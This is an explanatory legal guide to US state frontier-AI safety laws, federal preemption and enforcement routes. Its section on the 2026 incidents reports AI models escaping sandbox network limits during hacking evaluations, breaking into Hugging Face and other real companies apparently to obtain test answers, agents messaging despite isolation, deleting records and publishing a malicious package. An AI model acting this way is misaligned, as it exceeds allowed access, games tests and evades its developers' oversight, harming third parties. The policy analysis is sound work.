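# US legal options for AI safety advocacy: state and federal routes to regulating frontier AI developers

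## Who in the United States has legal power over a frontier AI developer?

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT series or Anthropic's Claude. Legal power over these companies is divided among Congress, the fifty state legislatures, several federal agencies, state attorneys general and the courts, with no single regulator in charge. A legislature can require a developer to publish a safety framework, a written account of how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. An attorney general can demand documents and sue, and a judge can order a company to stop a practice. Private citizens and advocacy groups cannot give a company orders, but they can lobby, complain to officials and sometimes go to court themselves.

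### Statutes, rules, enforcement and lawsuits

A statute is a law that a legislature passes, usually with the signature of a governor or the president. Its requirements may not take effect until long after that. For example, Colorado enacted a law against discrimination by automated decision systems in May 2024 but later delayed its requirements until at least June 2026, as Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) note in *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for lawmakers.

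Agencies make rules, which also have the force of law, but only within the authority that a statute gives them. Advocates who want an agency to impose safety testing therefore have to find a statute that already allows it, or persuade Congress to pass one. A federal agency normally publishes a draft rule, takes public comments, responds to them and then issues the final version.

In an enforcement action, the government applies existing law to a particular company. It often begins with a civil investigative demand, a compulsory request for documents or testimony before any lawsuit. The law need not mention AI. For example, the federal government and every state have some form of consumer protection law that bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and a company can violate it by misdescribing a chatbot's safety.

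Private lawsuits are harder to start. The plaintiff needs standing, the legal right to bring that particular claim, which usually requires an injury to the plaintiff. A general fear of where AI is heading is not ordinarily enough, though some state courts grant standing more readily than federal courts do. The plaintiff also needs a law to sue under. This can be judge-made law, such as negligence or public nuisance (an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as safety), or a statute with a private right of action, which lets private parties, and not only officials, sue over violations. Illinois's biometric data law has one. Plaintiffs used that law, along with other states' privacy laws, to sue the facial recognition company Clearview AI, and Curl and Rozenshtein put the resulting settlement at $50 million.

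Winning parties can also get different remedies. A civil penalty is money paid to the government for breaking a law. It doesn't require a criminal conviction, and a company can owe one even if nobody was hurt. Damages are money paid to the injured party, roughly in proportion to the injury. An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, and a company that defies one risks punishment for contempt of court.

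Advocates who mainly want to prevent a future disaster would naturally seek an injunction, because a court can grant one before the harm occurs, but injunctions are hard to win. In deciding whether to grant a preliminary injunction, which lasts while the case proceeds, a federal judge considers whether the plaintiff is likely to win the case, whether the plaintiff faces harm that money cannot repair, how the order would burden each side, and where the public interest lies. Developers can also seek injunctions against governments. Federal courts have already blocked election deepfake laws in Hawaii and California on free-speech grounds.

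### How states and the federal government divide the work

Congress has only the powers that the Constitution lists, but one of them, the power to regulate commerce among the states, easily covers companies that sell AI services nationwide. States don't need a listed power to act, because they have a general authority to protect the health and safety of their residents. Within limits, that authority extends to companies based elsewhere that do business with those residents. California and the federal government can therefore both regulate a product from a developer headquartered in San Francisco, and Florida can regulate the same product when it is sold to Floridians.

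Under the doctrine of preemption, valid federal law overrides state law that conflicts with it or regulates an area Congress has reserved for the federal government. Congress can preempt state law explicitly in a statute, or a court can infer preemption. Congress can also choose whether to set a national minimum that states may exceed (a floor) or a limit that they may not (a ceiling). Much of the argument over federal AI bills is about this choice.

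So far, there is little federal law that could displace state law. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, only narrow measures such as the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which requires online platforms to remove intimate deepfakes once someone notifies them. State lawmakers have been far more active. By Curl and Rozenshtein's count, they introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly double the previous year's number, and enacted almost 150. But that count includes everything from campaign deepfakes to hiring software, so it is a poor measure of how much states regulate frontier developers. Only a handful of state statutes, the first of them California's, address catastrophic risk, meaning mass death, mass injury or very large financial damage from a model. Each statute sets its own thresholds for these harms.

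### What "frontier" means in law

A law aimed at the most capable models has to define which models it covers. Legislators have mostly used training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations performed while training a model. The usual threshold is 10^26 operations, which would take a machine doing a billion billion operations a second a little over three years. State legislators adopted this threshold after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used it for a federal reporting requirement. That requirement lapsed when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

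Compute is a practical basis for a legal threshold because developers can estimate it before training starts, outsiders can roughly check it against chips and electricity, and it tends to rise with a model's abilities. A compute threshold also exempts universities and small firms, which cannot afford training runs of that size. But compute is only a proxy for danger. As training methods improve, developers can get the same abilities from fewer operations, so a fixed threshold may miss models that its drafters would have wanted to cover. Tests of a model's abilities would assess danger more directly, but they come later and depend heavily on who designs them.

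### The incidents of 2026

Officials and plaintiffs are now applying this body of law to a series of events in 2026, most of which began during the developers' own testing.

The best known is the intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models were responsible. It had been measuring their hacking ability on an internal test, with their usual refusals reduced and without the safeguards it puts on released products. The models were supposed to have no open internet access, but they obtained it and broke into Hugging Face's production systems, apparently to get the test's answers. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that month. Another was a more capable research prototype, which OpenAI has since deactivated.

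The attack ran from 9 to 13 July, according to Forlini's (2026) timeline in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. Most of its roughly 17,600 actions achieved nothing. Muncaster (2026) reports in *OpenAI* that METR, a research nonprofit that examined the episode, found 1,206 AI agents (copies of a model working on tasks with software tools) exchanging messages when they should have been isolated from each other. Over 700 of them took part in the attack, METR found.

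The known harm is more modest. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July before the company knew whose models were behind the attack, reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It reported no evidence of tampering with public models and datasets. The company was still checking whether the intruder had reached customer data. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) later put the number of customer datasets reached at five. OpenAI acknowledged that its models had also got into one account on each of four other services.

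It is less clear when OpenAI knew. OpenAI says its security team discovered the activity internally. Forlini, citing Reuters, reports that the company realised what had happened after Hugging Face's public disclosure, with employees noticing signs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July. In a fuller report in August, OpenAI traced the agents' unauthorised communication back to May and conceded that staff who opened a security incident on 5 July had missed its significance. Such dates can matter a good deal in law because several of the newer rules require developers to report critical safety incidents involving frontier models, and a reporting deadline has to run from some moment.

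OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, described three cases, among some 141,000 test runs, in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The company had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them online.

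In the case Anthropic considered most serious, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed public for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get further into a security firm's infrastructure. An internal research model broke into another company's application and stopped when it identified the target as real. Neither of the two victims Anthropic had reached by then had noticed anything.

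On 9 September Anthropic added a fourth break-in, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and reported that Opus 4.7 had also deleted records in the earlier case. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as bad. This is somewhat reassuring, but the company ran the search itself, largely with Claude, and its July search had missed a case. METR has agreed to investigate independently. The tally excludes a separate incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported from its own testing of Mythos 5.

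In July, Anthropic called the break-ins closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. By September it judged the models' behaviour misaligned, saying they had been reckless and had read the evidence in ways that let them carry on. The change may matter legally, because an internet connection left open by mistake looks like ordinary carelessness, perhaps shared with the contractor that built the tests, while a model's tendency to carry on regardless looks more like a flaw in the product. Either way the defendant is a company, because nobody can fine or enjoin a model. Cris Thomas, of the security firm Semgrep, made a similar point about Hugging Face, saying that people had designed the experiment, lowered the guardrails and kept it running.

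On 26 September, Mills (2026) reported a much larger number in *Scoop*. Unnamed sources said that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken steps that evaluators would consider problematic. The total combines testing with real-world use and failed attempts with successful ones, and includes some exercises designed to provoke bad behaviour, so it is not a count of break-ins. Most of the incidents had caused no real-world harm that the sources knew of. With hundreds of thousands of test runs, even a low rate of misbehaviour produces a total that large.

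Some of the cases already public were clearly harmful. OpenAI's agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users, breached an Australian government website, and tried to get into American government sites. OpenAI announced that it would pause training its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Two days after the report, Florida's attorney general, who had sued OpenAI in June, cited it in a request for a temporary injunction (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*).

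### The routes compared

The times below are rough estimates from ordinary American practice. Appeals can add a year or more to any of the court routes.

| Route | Who can start it | Who decides | What it can compel | Rough time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State statute | A state legislator; in some states, voters by petition | Legislature and governor, or voters | Safety frameworks, incident reports, audits; civil penalties for violations | Months to pass, often a year or more to take effect |
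| Federal statute | A member of Congress | Congress and the president | Anything within Congress's powers, including preemption of state law | Usually years; most bills die |
| Federal agency rule | The agency; anyone may petition for one | The agency, subject to court review | Only what an existing statute authorises | One to several years |
| Federal agency enforcement | The agency, sometimes after a complaint | The agency or a court | Documents and testimony, changes in conduct, sometimes money | Months to investigate, years if the company fights |
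| State attorney general's action | The attorney general | A state or federal court | Documents, injunctions, civil penalties, refunds to consumers | Weeks to months for a temporary order, years for a final one |
| Private suit for an injunction | A person or group with standing | A judge | An end to, or change in, the conduct at issue | Weeks to months for a temporary order, years for a final one |
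| Damages suit | An injured person or business | A judge or jury, unless the parties settle | Money | Often two to five years |
| Charity, company or securities law | An attorney general, shareholders or the securities regulator, depending on the claim | Usually a court | Loyalty to a charitable purpose, access to company records, money for investors | Months for records, years for a trial |
| Whistleblower complaint | An employee or former employee | An agency or a court | Reinstatement, back pay, sometimes an official investigation | Months to years |

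## What do the state laws on frontier AI require?

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws aimed specifically at frontier developers. California's is in force, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027. All three work mainly through disclosure. The largest developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and tell the state about certain serious incidents, but they don't need official approval to train or release a model.

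### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, applies to two groups of companies. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also had gross revenue above $500 million, including its affiliates' revenue, in the previous calendar year.

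Most of SB 53's demanding duties, and all of its civil penalties, apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must still report critical safety incidents, publish basic facts about new models and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. The law judges size by revenue, not money raised from investors, so a well-funded laboratory with no revenue could train a frontier model and face no civil penalty under SB 53 for concealing an incident.

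A large frontier developer must publish its safety framework on its website. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Another topic is how the company manages the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

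SB 53 lets each company decide what its framework contains, without prescribing a particular test or setting a maximum level of risk. But a company that fails to follow its own framework breaks the law, so a voluntary promise becomes enforceable once it is in the framework. This also gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague. A company can replace an inconvenient promise with a weaker one by publishing the new version and a justification, and SB 53 gives the state no power to reject the change.

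When a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a transparency report. A smaller developer's report needs little more than the release date, the supported languages and types of output, the intended uses, any restrictions and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can include all of this in the system card, the technical document that developers usually publish with a new model. Companies may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must describe the kind of material they removed and keep the unredacted version for five years.

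A company does not have to publish a transparency report on a model that only its own staff use. A large developer must instead send the California Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The public therefore learns little about models that are only used internally, although most of the known incidents of 2026 began in the developers' own testing.

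The rules on incidents depend on the statute's definition of catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model (1) giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, (2) carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, or (3) evading the control of its developer or user.

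A critical safety incident is any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm resulting from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

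A developer has 15 days after discovering such an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public, including advocates, can also file reports. The office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's. The state's public records law does not apply to developers' reports. From 1 January 2027, the office must give the legislature and the governor an annual summary with identifying details removed.

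Only the attorney general can sue for civil penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation, depending on severity. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. Penalties would be negligible for the leading developers unless the attorney general could prove many violations. The prospect of a public lawsuit, in which the state could demand internal documents, is probably a stronger deterrent than the penalties.

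SB 53 also protects certain employees who report dangers and lets them sue if a developer retaliates. It leaves developers' duties under other laws in place, but overrides any local rule adopted since 1 January 2025 specifically to regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. As a condition of signing it, Governor Kathy Hochul got legislators to rewrite the bill based on California's law, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). She signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

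The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, contains no ban on release. It uses California's thresholds and definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. The required frameworks and transparency reports are nearly identical in the two states, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes them as identical. However, New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each topic, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, an announcement from the bill's sponsor, presents the requirement for detail as one of the improvements on California's law, though its value will depend on whether anyone enforces it.

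The reporting deadlines differ more clearly. A developer in New York has 72 hours, not 15 days, to report a critical safety incident. The period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A company therefore can't gain time by delaying its conclusion. Penalties are also higher for repeat offenders, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Again, only the attorney general can sue for them, and only large developers are liable.

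New York is also creating an office to administer the law, within the Department of Financial Services, the agency that supervises the state's banks and insurers. Large developers will fund the office in proportional shares. Each must file a disclosure statement naming its main owners and contacts, and renew it every two years. Without a current statement, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. This requirement resembles a licence, but the act does not provide for the office to refuse a statement because a model is dangerous. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, plus any fees owed.

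The office's power to make rules may turn out to matter more, because the office can consider additional reporting and publication requirements without going back to the legislature. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services can make rules only to recognise federal reporting standards as equivalent to the state's, so California has to pass another bill to change what developers must report.

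### Illinois and its audits

Illinois became the third state with a frontier safety law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 7 July 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The act copies its thresholds and incident definitions from earlier state law. It requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours to both the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general.

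Its main addition is an annual independent audit of each large developer, starting in 2028. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to unredacted documents, and the auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied and assess its internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

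Advocates also wanted audits in the California and New York laws, but the provisions were left out of the final versions, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. MultiState adds that the delay until 2028 gives the field time to build the necessary expertise. However, an audit under the Illinois law checks compliance, not whether a model is safe, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass.

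| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Companies with the full duties | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Same | Same |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
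| Usual reporting deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours after a reasonable belief |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Disclosure statement | Not required | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
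| Who can sue for penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| First annual summary of incidents | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) is the source for the Illinois penalties. Each of the three states will also accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own if it has designated the federal standard as equivalent. Illinois will designate only a federal standard that includes comparable audits.

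*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published in November, names New York and Illinois as the states with frameworks inspired by SB 53. It defends the disclosure model these frameworks share on the grounds that legislators who act too early may lock in ineffective rules, while those who wait may leave the public exposed to serious harm. Disclosure gives legislators evidence for better rules later, provided that someone outside the companies can check what the companies disclose. So far, the provisions for outside checking are weaker than those for disclosure. SB 53 gives California no power to inspect a developer's systems or run its own tests.

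### What SB 1047 would have added

A year before SB 53, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a more ambitious bill by the same author, state senator Scott Wiener. In its analysis of SB 53, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and its approach "very light-touch".

SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Critical harm meant mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage or something comparably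 grave. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act contains a shutdown requirement or such a ban.

SB 1047 would also have required annual independent audits, and it would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who were buying enough capacity to train a covered model. The attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction. Where a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For any covered model, those maximums would have exceeded $10 million and $30 million.

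The disagreement over SB 1047 was partly about whether anyone could apply its central standard. Supporters thought a developer spending $100 million on a model could reasonably be expected to judge whether it was safe to release. Opponents replied that tests for catastrophic capabilities were immature and that a company could not predict what a court would find unreasonable. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out large, expensive models regardless of how people used them, and so might give the public a false sense of security.

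SB 53 avoids most of this argument by requiring companies to disclose their own judgements. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that even this bill became weaker after lobbying by the technology industry.

### Why SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face intrusion

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was an early test of California's SB 53. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), citing Politico, also reports that the incident fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules. OpenAI disclosed the incident voluntarily.

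The law clearly covers OpenAI. Its revenue is far above $500 million, and the two models involved almost certainly took more than 10^26 operations to train. One of them was an unreleased prototype, but the definition of a frontier model does not require a release, and the state's reporting form must include a question about whether an incident involved internal use. The outcome therefore depends on whether what happened fits one of the four kinds of critical safety incident.

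Access to model weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Nobody has reported that the agents took a frontier model's weights or that anyone was hurt.

Harm from a catastrophic risk is a closer match, at least for the agents' conduct. They carried out a cyberattack, apparently without meaningful human oversight, and evaded OpenAI's control. But the statute covers a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, and such a risk materialises only when harm on that scale occurs. The agents reached a limited number of datasets and some credentials, and the damage was far below $1 billion even with the cost of the clean-up. A fall in either company's value would not count towards the total, because SB 53 excludes lost equity.

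The loss-of-control category doesn't apply either. OpenAI arguably did lose control of its models, but the statute again requires death or bodily injury for this category, and property damage alone is not enough, however large.

The remaining category, deception, doesn't require any injury and is the only one with a serious argument for reporting. The models got around the restrictions on their internet access, and the agents exchanged messages despite their intended isolation, but escaping through a software vulnerability defeats a control without obviously deceiving anyone. Trying to obtain a test's answers comes closer to deception, since a model that used them would give its developer a false impression of its abilities.

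The behaviour must also occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI was evaluating its models' hacking ability, not their willingness to deceive OpenAI, so this exclusion might not apply, although a company would surely invoke it. Finally, the behaviour must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. An official who wanted a report could have argued that agents able to break into another company's production systems met that condition, but the state evidently read the category as a whole more narrowly.

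Employees reportedly noticed signs of their models' involvement in the intrusion over the weekend of 18 July. If the intrusion had been reportable, California's 15-day deadline, counted from the 18th, would have fallen on 2 August. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 21 July, the day OpenAI made the incident public. But the New York and Illinois laws use the same four categories of incident as California's, so they probably would not have required a report either.

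SB 53 could still apply in such a case, because it also penalises a large developer that departs from its own framework or misleads the public about how it manages catastrophic risk. A company that had promised more secure test environments than it ran might be liable on both counts. The state can also use other laws. California sued OpenAI over the hacking on 16 November, alleging that the company had misled the public about the safety of its products (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

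### Proposals to strengthen the law

On 21 August 2026, a month after its disclosure, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, saying the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen 2026: *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major AI laboratory to ask for changes to the law.

The company wanted a duty to monitor models during training and evaluation for potentially serious incidents. It defined these as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls.

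This definition would have covered the Hugging Face intrusion, because it sets no minimum for injuries or dollar losses. But it would not cover a model that sabotaged its own developer's safety research, because no third party would be compromised, and it might not cover one that destroyed an outside company's data without exposing it. Unless an amendment required developers to report intrusions as well as monitor for them, a developer could detect one and have no obligation to tell the state.

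OpenAI's motives drew some suspicion, though the gap it pointed out in the law is real whatever its reasons. It had lobbied against SB 53 the year before, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) notes in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. OpenAI also said its new safeguards for training and evaluation had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, a chief executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, pointed out that competitors may find such costs harder to absorb. That is a reasonable concern, but an amendment could limit the new duties to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, as SB 53 already does with its framework requirement. The duties would then apply to OpenAI's large rivals but not to most start-ups.

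Pho reports that Wiener thinks Newsom made a mistake in vetoing SB 1047 and signing the narrower SB 53. The incident reporting rules in SB 1047 support his view. They would have required developers to report within 72 hours any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if the harm did not occur. This included incidents in which a model acted autonomously in a way that no user had requested. The Hugging Face episode fits that description far better than it fits anything in SB 53, although OpenAI could have disputed how much the episode increased the risk.

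It is less certain that SB 1047 would have prevented the intrusion. Its ban on using dangerous models exempted training and reasonable evaluation, and OpenAI was evaluating its models at the time. The bill's cybersecurity and full shutdown requirements would have been more relevant, but their effect would have depended on how well OpenAI carried them out.

A better reporting rule would need to cover near misses without overwhelming the state with trivial ones. An office that received all of the tens of thousands of cases reportedly under review in September could easily overlook the few that mattered. A workable compromise might require prompt reports whenever a model enters an outside system without permission, and periodic totals for lesser misbehaviour.

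No such amendment appears to have followed. OpenAI made its request only ten days before the legislature's session ended on 31 August. California did enact two AI auditing bills that session, AB 1405 and SB 813, which create a state-recognised framework with independent verification organisations, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). But in November, Ziosi and colleagues still wrote that California needed to secure fuller reporting of serious incidents, among other things.

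California's next regular session opens on 7 December 2026. A bill passed in 2027 would ordinarily take effect in January 2028, or sooner if two-thirds of each house voted to treat it as urgent. New York could move faster, since its new office may be able to issue a rule requiring reports of near misses once the RAISE Act takes effect.

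## Can Washington override the state laws?

Congress can override state laws on frontier AI by passing a statute, but had not done so by early December 2026. President Trump has tried to get part of the same result through an executive order, lawsuits and conditions on federal money, but these have not displaced the frontier AI laws in California, New York or Illinois. The administration has come closest with an older Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, which state legislators replaced during a lawsuit that the Justice Department had joined.

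### Three kinds of preemption

Preemption rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019), a legal primer for Congress, divides preemption into express and implied forms, and splits implied preemption into field and conflict preemption.

Express preemption is when Congress writes the override into the statute. The federal cigarette labelling law, for example, bars states from requiring any health statement on cigarette packets beyond the federal warning.

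Field preemption applies when Congress regulates a subject so thoroughly, or the federal interest in it is so dominant, that courts infer Congress left no room for state regulation. In 1941 the Supreme Court struck down Pennsylvania's system for registering foreign residents because Congress had created a national one.

Conflict preemption applies when nobody could obey both the state and federal laws, or when the state law would obstruct Congress's goals. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), an injured driver argued that Honda was negligent in selling a car without an airbag. The Supreme Court held that the claim was preempted because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint, and the claim would have defeated that choice.

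Federal regulation of a product doesn't always displace state law. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court let a patient sue a drug company under state law over an inadequate warning, even though federal regulators had approved the label. Courts also start by presuming that Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional powers over matters such as health and safety, as LegiSource's *Federal Law as Law of the Land* explains. Congress has passed so little law on AI that a developer trying to escape SB 53 would struggle to find a federal scheme that fills the field or conflicts with the state statute.

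### Floors and ceilings

When Congress regulates, it can set a floor or a ceiling. The federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour is a floor, because states may require more. The cigarette labelling law sets a ceiling on warnings, because states may not add to the federal ones.

Suppose Congress required developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York could keep its 72-hour deadline if the federal rule were a floor, but not if it were a ceiling. Congress can also mix the two with a savings clause, which protects certain categories of state law from preemption. A moratorium is more extreme because it stops states from regulating and need not replace their laws with any federal requirement.

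### The moratorium vote and the executive order

The 2025 budget package known as the One Big Beautiful Bill originally included a ten-year ban on state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. That margin exaggerates the opposition, because some senators who had supported the ban, including Ted Cruz, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. Republicans then tried to put preemption into the annual defence bill and failed again in December, as Bloomberg Law's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* reports.

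On 11 December 2025, Trump signed the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), previously titled "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National Artificial Intelligence Policy". The order commits the government to a "minimally burdensome" national framework and directs agencies to act against state laws that obstruct it.

An executive order cannot repeal or suspend a state statute. It directs the executive branch and has the force of law only when it rests on power that the Constitution or an act of Congress gives the president. Federal regulations can preempt state law, but only within the authority Congress has given the agency. No act of Congress lets the president cancel state AI laws. The order therefore relies on indirect methods, as the law firm Goodwin (2025) observes. State AI laws stay enforceable unless a court or Congress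 intervenes, according to ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025). A developer that stopped complying with SB 53 because of the order would therefore still risk California's penalties.

### What the order had produced by December 2026

The order gave the Justice Department 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose sole job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The department announced it on 9 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The task force can argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is unlawful for some other reason. The department has since intervened in the Colorado case and filed a brief supporting a challenge to a Minnesota law. It does not appear to have started a case of its own against a state AI law. *Justice Department creates new task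 force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) reports that the department created another AI task force in November to police misuse of the technology.

The Commerce Department had until 11 March to publish a list of "onerous" state laws and identify those the task force should challenge. It missed the deadline, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026), and no list appears to have come out since. The order names only Colorado's law, but Baker Botts thought that SB 53 and the RAISE Act could be listed too. Commerce must look for, among other things, laws that may violate the First Amendment by forcing developers to disclose information. If the frontier laws are listed, this is the most likely ground, since they work mainly by disclosure.

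Several other parts of the order depend on this list. Commerce was supposed to make states with listed laws ineligible, as far as federal law allows, for the money left in a $42 billion broadband programme after it has paid for building networks. That could be as much as $21 billion. By 29 September Commerce had issued neither this policy nor its general guidance on how states may spend the leftover money, according to Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026). The delay affects states whether or not they regulate AI, and senators from both parties have complained about it.

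Under the order, other agencies must also consider attaching similar conditions to their discretionary grants. A state that already had an offending law could keep its grant by agreeing not to enforce the law while it received the money. No such agreement appears to be public. The threat of losing grants could still discourage a state that depends heavily on federal grants from passing a new law.

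The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, has the task most relevant to frontier developers. It must consider adopting a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The FCC has until 90 days after Commerce publishes the list to open the proceeding, and Commerce has not yet published it. If the FCC adopted a standard, opponents would ask a court whether a communications regulator has any authority over AI models.

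The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, has got further. The order directed it to explain when federal law against deceptive practices preempts state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. It also missed the March deadline, but published a proposal in July and took comments until the end of that month. It does not appear to have issued a final version.

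The FTC reasons that people expect accurate answers from AI systems, so a company that secretly steers its system's answers toward an ideological goal may be deceiving its customers. If a state law forces the company to do this, then on the FTC's theory the state law conflicts with the federal ban on deception, which overrides it. The FTC (2026) offered Colorado's AI Act as an example, although Colorado had repealed that version of the law in May.

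The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, urged the commission to withdraw the proposal. EFF (2026) argued that the FTC cannot preempt state laws that Congress has not displaced, and that the proposal would violate the First Amendment by making the commission a judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough. The claimed conflict may also be avoidable. The FTC is concerned with undisclosed goals, so a company might be able to obey both laws by telling users how it had adjusted its model. The law firm Steptoe notes that the proposed statement would be guidance, not a binding rule. The statement poses little threat to SB 53, which does not require companies to change a model's answers.

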